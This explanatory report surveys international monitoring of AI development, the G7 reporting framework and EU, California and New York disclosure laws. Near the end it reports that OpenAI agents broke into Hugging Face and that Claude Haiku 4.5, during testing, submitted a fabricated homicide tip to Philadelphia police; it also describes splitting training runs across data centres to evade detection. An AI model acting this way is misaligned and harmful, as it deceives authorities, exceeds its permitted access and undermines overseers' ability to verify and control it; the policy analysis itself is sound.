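# International monitoring of AI development: transparency standards, military confidence-building and competition policy

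## The three kinds of coordination and the terms they use

International monitoring of AI development means finding out what other states and companies are doing with advanced AI, so that someone can act on the findings. Most of it concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models and may use a new one internally for months before outsiders can try it.

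Each of the three kinds of coordination addresses a different problem. Governments and the public do not know what AI developers are doing, so they cannot tell whether a company is keeping its promises or a rival state is honoring an agreement. Disclosure rules, audits and verification are meant to give them that information. Confidence-building is meant to reduce the risk that armed forces using machine learning will misread each other, because a drone that crosses a border after a software fault looks much like one that a commander sent. Competition policy is meant to address the risk that a few firms will gain control of a technology that most other industries come to depend on.

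The ten cases begin with disclosure and move towards more intrusive checking, from a voluntary questionnaire to how the United States and China could check each other. Three military cases follow, then two on competition law, which developers may break if they agree among themselves to slow down.

### Five instruments and how they differ

Monitoring is the regular collection of information about AI research, computing capacity, models and their use. It does not require anyone's consent. For example, the research institute Epoch AI compiles its public database *Data centers* from satellite images and permits.

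A transparency standard is a fixed list of what a developer or state discloses, in what form, to whom and when. Under the G7's reporting framework, AI developers answer a common questionnaire about how they manage risk, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers. Readers can then compare companies, but they have to rely on what each company reports about itself.

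Verification means checking, without relying on a party's word, that it is keeping a commitment. Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative say an ideal scheme would satisfy one actor that another is following the rules while keeping both actors' most important secrets safe. The need to protect those secrets makes verification hard. The usual example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear technology to military purposes. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reviews the agency's tools to see what they could offer AI. Unlike monitoring, verification needs an agreed rule to check against. In a third-party audit, an outside body with access to non-public material examines a developer's models or safety practices. This comes close to verification, except that the developer often decides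 how much the auditor sees.

A confidence-building measure is a step by which rival states reduce the risk of misreading each other without limiting their forces. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, European states, the United States and Canada agreed to announce military manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead, so that nobody would mistake an exercise for an invasion. Limits on weapons require much more of states. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that military AI needs checks involving several parties, whereas current AI commitments rest on self-verification. For example, a state can easily promise human control, meaning that a person and not an AI system takes a given military decision, but a rival has few ways to check whether the state keeps that promise.

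Competition policy is the body of law and enforcement that stops firms from gaining or abusing power over a market. In December 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission sued to stop the chip company Nvidia from buying Arm, whose designs Nvidia's rivals also use, and the two companies abandoned the deal two months later. A competition authority can demand internal documents, which most bodies concerned with AI safety cannot, but it uses this power to investigate markets, not what a model can do. The worry in AI is market concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. In an older forecast, CNAS, a Washington think tank, expected rising training costs to produce an oligopoly at the frontier. It also expected the cost of reaching any given level of capability to fall about a thousandfold in five years, which would soon let many others match the leaders' earlier capabilities.

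### The 2021 proposal for government monitoring

Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, proposed that governments measure and monitor AI, much as they measure inflation to manage the economy and count traffic to plan roads. Jess Whittlestone was then at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark at the AI company Anthropic. They used "measurement" to mean gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and "monitoring" to mean repeating the measurement over time so that a government notices changes. They thought the existing habit of convening experts when a problem came up was too slow and too ad hoc.

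Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to monitor both the AI systems already in use and new capabilities as they emerged. Systems in use had been audited occasionally. In 2018 a research project called Gender Shades found that commercial face-analysis products performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and in 2019 the US standards institute NIST tested more than a hundred face-recognition systems and found large demographic differences. They wanted a continuous stream of such results. Governments could track new capabilities through counts of research papers, scores on standard tests, and the amounts of data and computing power each advance needed. They also suggested pilot projects, including a national record of harm caused by AI systems and a running estimate of who controls the talent, data and computing power. Incident registers and competition inquiries are now meant to collect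 much the same information.

A footnote in the paper says governments would look at what is commercially available and would not seek more access to corporate information than an ordinary customer gets. That made sense in a field that published nearly everything, but it does not work for a model that no customer can buy. British proposals soon went further. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) asked how government could monitor the development of large general models as well as their deployment. GovAI's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* would have had leading developers voluntarily report capability tests and computing needs to a government office before release.

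### What outsiders can see

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) separates three questions about an exported chip: where it is, who is using it, and what they are using it for. The same questions apply to AI development in general, and each is harder for outsiders to answer than the one before.

Advanced chips are easiest to count at the factory because so few companies make them. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. Chips are harder to track after they are sold. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China. The rest belonged to a mix of smaller known companies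 and unidentified owners.

Data centres are visible because they are large and give off a lot of heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts search satellite images for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They count the cooling units and fans, use the count to estimate how much power the computers draw, and then estimate the number of chips from the power and the likely chip type. At a Google building in Omaha, they calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling capacity from seven cooling towers with two fans each, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they first mistook the cooling equipment for a different type and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

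Epoch AI's database, *AI data centers*, covers 96 sites. The largest by computing capacity is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, the Nvidia chip used as the common unit. The database also includes a November 2026 study of a Huawei site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, with an estimated 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity as of 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Small sites are the obvious gap, because satellites can reliably detect only sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

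It is harder to establish who is using a data centre than where it is. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud partners own virtually all of the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, and the arrangements for individual sites are often secret. A large data centre is also not necessarily used by a frontier developer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives a best guess that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in the world.

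A training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a model, is visible to the developer and partly visible to its cloud provider. Others have only indirect evidence. Power draw may show whether chips are training a model or serving customers, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) judges the signal too coarse to enforce a ban on particular kinds of development. Developers can also make a run harder to detect by splitting it across data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes using twenty data centres with 5,000 H100s each instead of one with 100,000, and argues that a state determined to cheat could afford this even if it cost 30 per cent more.

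Anyone can test a released model, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study of public models by the evaluation organisation METR, finds that testing is becoming harder. For unreleased models, outsiders depend on what the company chooses to publish. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training (lower is better). He admitted that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). In response, Anthropic's chief science officer published the loss curve for Anthropic's models and remarked that "labs rarely share this kind of data" (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing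 the frontier*).

The curves showed how far public knowledge lags behind Anthropic's internal models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, identifies three unreleased models from August, September and November. On Anthropic's own index of combined test results, the November model scored 186.3, against 179.4 for the company's best public model. The report also gives a reason not to rely on loss alone. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower index score (137 against 149), because o3 owed much of its ability to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards the model for succeeding at practice tasks.

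A company's internal use of its models is the least visible of all, and it matters because the models now help to build their successors. METR spent 11 weeks examining this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff saw performance data on unreleased models, figures on computing and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed. No outsider could have made even this rough estimate from public material, but readers cannot check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.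 Anthropic has since set out to publish some figures voluntarily. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee the AI agents, and where the computing power goes, with outside evaluators inside the company to check.

Deployment is more open because customers see what a product does for them, but only the developer and its business partners see the whole pattern of use. AI incidents, events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused serious harm, are also only partly visible to outsiders (the exact definition varies between laws and agreements). Whittlestone and Clark pointed to one public collection, the AI Incident Database, which the Partnership on AI launched in 2020. Such collections include only reported incidents, and people outside a company may never learn of a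 near miss inside it.

### Training compute and the 10^26 line

With so much out of sight, lawmakers have leaned on one quantity that a developer can work out in advance. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, written as a power of ten. A rule of thumb gives it:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments that make up the training text. For each token the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 4 × 10^11 parameters (400 billion) and 2 × 10^13 tokens (20 trillion) therefore needs

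6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 operations.

In models that use only some of their parameters on each token, only those count.

An H100 performs at most about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, which developers commonly use for training. Ten thousand H100s would finish this run in 28 days at full speed, or in about 70 days at 40 per cent of that speed, which is more realistic.

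A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. Laws in California and New York set it at 10^26 operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) lists several advantages: a developer can estimate the compute before training starts, a cloud provider can check it without learning trade secrets, and the rule spares small firms because compute is expensive. The paper also acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk.

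The proxy has since become worse. The rule of thumb covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but leaves out reinforcement learning. Developers can add those operations to the total, but Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argues that a plain sum still misleads, because an operation used for training a model to reason raised its ability far more than one used for pretraining. Outsiders often cannot calculate the sum. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in 2026, it did not disclose the number of parameters or the training data, according to the newsletter issue *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*.

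In early December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, in many cases far fewer. Outside guesses had been too high. In a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) says the figure includes the later stages of training and calls the disclosure very bad news for agreements that depend on checking compute. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models. Even so, satellites could miss some training runs at the frontier. A site with 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed would complete 10^26 operations in about five months, and a site of that size is about the smallest that satellites reliably find.

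## The G7 reporting framework for AI developers

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, took up generative AI at its Hiroshima summit in May 2023. By December its ministers had adopted a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. The code lists 11 actions for developers, including identifying and reducing risks and reporting publicly on their systems.

At first, nobody could check who followed the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) code of conduct. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology, recounts how the G7 tried to fix this. In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, G7 ministers committed to monitoring how organisations applied the code, with the OECD's help. The OECD drafted a questionnaire, tested it that summer and launched it in February 2025 at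 the AI Action Summit in Paris. Twenty organisations in ten countries took part in the trial, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

### What a developer files and what the OECD checks

The first version of the questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions under seven headings.

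| Heading | Questions | Example, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | How do you test a system before it leaves development? |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | How do you protect unreleased model weights? |
| Transparency reporting | 5 | Do you give the sources of your training data? |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | Do you report incidents publicly? |
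| Content authentication and provenance | 2 | Do you label or watermark AI-generated content? |
| Research and investment in safety | 4 | What research do you fund to reduce social risks? |
| Human and global interests | 4 | Do you support digital literacy? |

Model weights are the trained parameters of a model, and anyone with a copy can run it.

An organisation can file a report if its home country belongs to the OECD or to the Global Partnership on AI, or adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. It must answer every question, attest that the answers are true to the best of its knowledge, and file again at least every 12 months. The OECD then publishes the report in full and lists the organisation, with its logo, under the "HAIP Brand".

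Before publication, OECD staff check that the organisation comes from an eligible country, that it has left no question blank and that its links work. They "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions", according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. A listing does not mean that the OECD endorses the organisation or certifies that it follows the code.

The only penalty is removal from the list. The OECD may remove an organisation that misses its yearly report, ignores a request for more information, gives inaccurate answers or acts against what it reported. The last two grounds can be used only if someone discovers the discrepancy, and the rules don't assign anyone to look for it. The OECD may ask for non-public supporting material, so it could check more than it does. The reports must not contain confidential information, so readers mostly find things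 the company was already willing to publish.

### Who has reported

The OECD published 25 reports in 2025, and Bogen and colleagues list 24 of them. Of those, nine came from Japanese organisations and seven from American ones. Canadian and German organisations filed two apiece, and the other four reports came from South Korea, Israel, Denmark and Romania. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI filed, as did a South Korean preparatory school and three firms with fewer than ten employees. Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral are not on the list. Chinese companies could not have filed, because China belongs to none of the eligible groups.

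Growth then seems to have stopped for a while. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page kept by an advocacy group, still counted 25 organisations on 4 May 2026. At the end of that month the OECD launched version 2.0, a simpler questionnaire aimed partly at small firms, and more than 50 organisations pledged to complete it. The OECD's (2026) list of pledges includes OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, but not Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. A company can file without having pledged, but Anthropic's April 2025 report was due for renewal in April 2026.

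The OECD received 31 reports between June and September 2026, according to its *Inside AI risk management*. The OECD's public register shows at least four more from November, by organisations in South Korea, the United States, Japan and France. These are counts of reports, so an organisation that files every year appears more than once.

In September 2025, the OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks* analysed the first 20 reports. Organisations differed as widely in how they identified risks as in which risks concerned them, and larger technology firms tended to have more advanced risk assessment. In its press release, the OECD (2025) concluded that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, and that many were developing "increasingly sophisticated" methods. These included adversarial testing, in which people attack a system to find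 its faults, and the use of AI tools to study how models behave. The evidence for these conclusions is weak, because the OECD relied on the companies' own descriptions, which it had not checked, and a single round of reports cannot show whether methods are becoming more sophisticated.

Figures from version 2.0 are easier to use because several questions now combine tick-boxes with free text. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Of those 26, 20 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use and the data it can reach, as well as the model. A regulator could use that last figure, although it is also self-reported.

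### What a reader learns from OpenAI's report

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is one of the longer reports, at 30 pages. In its answer on testing before release, OpenAI describes how it prepared GPT-4o, its main model of 2024. More than 100 outside testers, who came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them, had access to successive versions for several months. OpenAI also names METR and a similar group, Apollo, as outside assessors. These details are specific enough that a reader could hold OpenAI to them. But OpenAI does not report in the answer what the testers found or whether a finding has ever delayed a release, and it refers readers to a separate document for the details. It also does not commit to testing later models as thoroughly.

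The answer on security is more general. OpenAI gives access to unreleased weights only to people whose roles require it, runs a team that looks for insider threats, and has an outside auditor review its security at least once a year. The answer leaves out how many people have access, who the auditor is and what the auditor concluded. Asked how often it reviews its security measures, OpenAI answers "continuously and iteratively".

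Readers of the reports learn least about incidents. Companies can answer only yes or no when asked whether they use incident reports to identify risks, and OpenAI answered yes. When asked later whether it reports incidents publicly, OpenAI replied that it does so "when appropriate", balancing transparency against security and confidentiality. It did not say how many incidents had occurred or what threshold an incident must meet to be published.

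Events in 2026 showed why a threshold would have been useful. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* finds that the public learned of this and similar cases only from independent research and from disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. A yearly questionnaire would have been too slow anyway. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that companies still decide how, when and what to report after such a breakout.

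Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is ten pages long, and nearly every answer refers the reader to a section of the Transparency Hub on the company's website. The hub may well contain more detail than OpenAI's answers do, but Anthropic can rewrite it at any time, so a reader cannot rely on the report to find out what the company was promising in April 2025.

Bogen and colleagues found similar weaknesses across the 24 reports. Companies described their testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most did not separate what they were already doing from what they planned. The form is partly to blame, because a question that begins "Does your organization" encourages a short answer. The study also found that companies under intense public scrutiny, which could have answered in more detail, sometimes gave less and pointed to their own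 documents.

### The argument over voluntary reporting

Filing takes little work, at least for a company that already has a compliance department. In June 2026 the French AI safety centre CeSIA compared the new questionnaire with the EU's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports that 80 per cent of the questions refer to requirements that the EU rules cover, and that 58 per cent of those align strongly or partly. A company could therefore reuse evidence it has prepared for the EU in a little under half of the questionnaire. Small firms have less to reuse, and Bogen and colleagues heard that some lack the staff to work out what to write.

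Participants told researchers that writing the report also helped them find gaps in their own policies and settle who was responsible for what. This is plausible, though they had chosen to take part.

Supporters hope that the reports will create peer pressure among companies. Salesforce, which files reports, argues in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that openness can help a company compete. This requires customers to be able to tell a good report from a bad one. In the first round, 13 organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models, so customers could not easily compare the reports. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 participants about scoring or ranking the reports and heard objections. Companies that expect to compare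 badly have a reason to object, but without some kind of comparison they face little pressure.

The framework also has a small audience. Bogen and colleagues surveyed 110 people in the AI field, and about half knew of the framework but not its details. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the general public probably knows much less.

Political acceptability is a stronger argument for the framework. Fifty-seven countries have joined a Friends Group that supports the Hiroshima Process, and it is hard to imagine so many agreeing to inspections. Yet the eligibility rules exclude organisations from as many as 13 of these countries, including Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates. Bogen and colleagues recommend letting them in. That would still leave out China, whose developers make the best openly downloadable models, and the G7 cannot get DeepSeek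 or Alibaba to report by redrafting the framework.

Critics object most to the lack of any penalty. A developer that drops off the OECD's list loses only a logo on a web page. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), a commentary on the G7 summit in Evian, argues that voluntary compliance produces "only a suggestion, not a standard". It points to the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. A country that ignores those standards risks being blacklisted, which damages its access to financial markets.

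Supporters reply that voluntary rules can adapt faster than laws. The questionnaire's history supports this, since the OECD replaced the first version after 15 months and added questions about agents. The OECD's *From “black box AI” to operational AI transparency* also cites the bodies that coordinate the internet, whose voluntary standards everybody now uses. That comparison is weak because a computer must follow internet standards to connect, while an AI company can keep operating without answering the questionnaire. Legal duties do not guarantee full disclosure either. In August 2026, as the EU began enforcing its rule that developers publish summaries of their training data, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries and judged that another 20 were missing.

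Several proposals would keep the framework voluntary but make it harder for companies to give vague or misleading answers. *From “black box AI” to operational AI transparency* suggests adding findings from evaluations of frontier models and aligning the questions with other efforts, such as the International AI Safety Report and NIST's risk management framework. Bogen and colleagues would add quantitative measures and have companies state which parts of a report an outsider has audited, who the auditor was, when the audit took place, and what it found. They also suggest that companies update a report after a serious incident or a large jump in capability instead of once a year, and that governments take good reports into account when they buy AI systems.

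The audit proposal would probably change the most. Readers can compare test scores only if companies run the same tests under the same conditions, and they still have to trust the scores a company reports for itself. Government purchasing could provide some of the missing incentive, although a company might then put more effort into writing a good report than into the practices the report describes. Companies also influence which questions the form includes. Microsoft worked on the OECD-led task force that developed version 2.0, according to IT Brief Australia. But fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force for the first version filed a report.

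### Whether developers have become more open

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an outside measure of how open developers are about their foundation models, the large general models on which others build products. Since October 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored the main developers on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses the wages it pays to people who label data. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports an average score of 37 in the first edition. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in December 2025.

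Part of that fall comes from changes in the measurement. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers added indicators, made several others stricter, and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. In 2024 the developers submitted reports on themselves. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that only seven of the 13 did so in 2025, and that the researchers compiled the other six reports, including Anthropic's. The 18-point fall therefore overstates the decline in transparency. But OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Anthropic also filed their first reports under the G7 framework in 2025, and the Index gives no sign that this made developers more open.

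Filing a report is also a weak indicator of how open a company is. IBM came first in the 2025 Index, but it is not in Bogen and colleagues' list of 24 reports or among the pledges of May 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on safety more broadly, ranks Anthropic first, partly for its relatively strong transparency, although Anthropic's G7 report is little more than a set of pointers. The same index ranks Mistral last, although Mistral pledged to file a report.

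Incidents and harm remain the largest gap in reporting. Partnership on AI, a non-profit with many AI companies among its members, reviewed more than 150 documents covering 13 providers of foundation models. The review examined, among other things, whether providers share usage information and report incidents, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). Outsiders now know more about how people use the models, but still little about the harm the models cause. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) also warns that companies increasingly disclose information only in private under both voluntary commitments and recent laws.

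## Disclosure laws in the EU, California and New York

The G7 questionnaire is voluntary, but the European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require similar disclosure for the largest models and set deadlines for reporting incidents. The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI products in general, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

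### Who has to report

The AI Act requires most developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. It places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than expected for that amount of compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or number of users.

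A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 as part of a package called the digital omnibus. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, until December 2027 or later. It left the main duties on general-purpose models in place, and on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce them. The Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market, and impose fines. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

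SB 53 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to any "frontier developer", a company that has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

New York's law is now nearly a copy of California's, and the amended text from the New York State Senate repeats California's main definitions almost word for word. The governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, negotiated changes with lawmakers, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the amendment replaced a definition of large developers based on compute with one based on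 revenue. Earlier drafts required third-party audits and protected whistleblowers, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final law does neither.

| | EU (Act and Code) | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | More than 10^26 operations, and for most duties revenue above $500 million | As in California |
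| Safety framework | Goes to the Commission's AI Office; public summary where needed | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions |
| Report on a new model | Goes to the AI Office by launch | Public by launch | Public by launch |
| Risk from internal use | Part of the wider risk assessment | Summary to the state every three months | Summary to the state every three months |
| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
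| Whistleblowers | General EU directive | Special protection for safety staff | Nothing in the Act |
| Largest fine | 3 per cent of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

### What the documents contain

A safety framework is a company's written plan for finding and limiting catastrophic risks. California defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps to create a weapon of mass destruction, escapes its developer's control, or commits a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight.

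California and New York let each company set its own thresholds for unacceptable risk. The company must explain how it tests against them and follow the framework it publishes, so a company that commits to less has fewer obligations. It may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The EU Code is more prescriptive and names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation of people. The AI Office receives a fuller version of the documents than the public does, so it learns more than the Californian regulator, but an ordinary reader probably learns more from the Californian documents.

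A frontier developer below the revenue threshold only has to report a new model's release date, languages, formats and intended uses, along with a web address and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. Both states accept the system cards that companies already publish with new models, so the reporting requirement probably changed little for companies such as Anthropic.

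In California, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models its own staff are using, including unreleased ones. This is one of the few legal requirements that give a government information about such models. Summaries are due every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services must agree to any change from the three-month schedule. The EU's AI Act mainly applies once a company puts a model on the market, so it may not cover a model that a company keeps entirely to itself, although the Code asks signatories to consider risks over a model's whole life.

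The public sees neither the internal-use summaries nor individual incident reports, because both states exempt them from their public-records laws. California will publish anonymised incident totals every year, with its first report due from 1 January 2027. New York's first report is due a year later.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

Because much of the reporting is confidential, employees may be the only people who notice that a company has left something out. SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" who warns the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. If the employee sues and shows that the warning contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal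 reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

The whistleblower protection in California's AI law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a problem while working on something else has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The EU's general whistleblowing directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 and applies regardless of a person's job title.

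A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million in the EU, but at most $1 million per violation in California, or 0.01 per cent of its revenue. California's fines apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so.

### If someone steals a model's weights

Suppose that on Wednesday 3 March 2027 a developer discovers that someone has copied the weights of its best model. The model is on sale in Europe and took more than 10^26 operations to train, and the company earns several billion dollars a year, so all three laws apply. As far as the developer knows, nobody has misused the copy yet.

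The EU Code lists the theft of model weights among serious cybersecurity breaches. A company that signed the Code must send a first report to the AI Office within five days, which here means by Monday 8 March. It must then update the report at least every four weeks and file a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. A company that did not sign must still report serious incidents "without undue delay" under the Act. But the Act defines these incidents by their harm, such as a death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property, and a company could argue that copying a file caused no such harm.

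The California and New York laws do not require a developer to report the theft of model weights unless it "results in death or bodily injury", because they do not otherwise count it as a critical safety incident. Each law also has a 24-hour rule for incidents that pose an imminent risk to life, but it applies only to critical safety incidents.

If the thieves use the model to attack a hospital, a patient dies and the developer finds out on 10 March, it must report the incident by 13 March in New York and by 25 March in California. If more lives are in danger, it must warn the police or another suitable authority within a day. But the developer may never find out, because the thieves would be running the model on their own machines, where it can't see what they do. Any report would reach the state after the harm, which an earlier warning might have prevented.

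SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers has a wider definition that also covers a theft of weights that causes damage to or loss of property, but it applies only to deciding which employees to protect. The developer's own framework could fill the gap, since it must describe how the company secures unreleased weights and responds to incidents. If the company promised there to report every theft, California could enforce that promise.

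### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing how Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invented and carried out tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions banned logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

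The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached an investigator. Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not tell the police until 7 October. Two days later the company published its account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes this and similar cases as having minimal real-world impact. The police criticised the company for taking two months to report the tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

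None of the three laws would have required a report. California's SB 53 only encourages reports for models below 10^26 training operations, and a small model such as Haiku may well fall below that threshold. Even if a frontier model had sent the tip, it would not have qualified, because nobody died or was injured. The law also covers incidents without physical harm if a model deceives its own developer to get around monitoring and thereby makes a catastrophe more likely, but here the model misled the police and was not trying to get past Anthropic's controls. New York's law uses the same definitions and was not yet in force.

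The nearest category under the AI Act is a breach of fundamental rights. A false accusation against an identifiable person might qualify, but this tip named nobody. The event was also a near miss, whereas all three laws mostly cover harm that has already happened.

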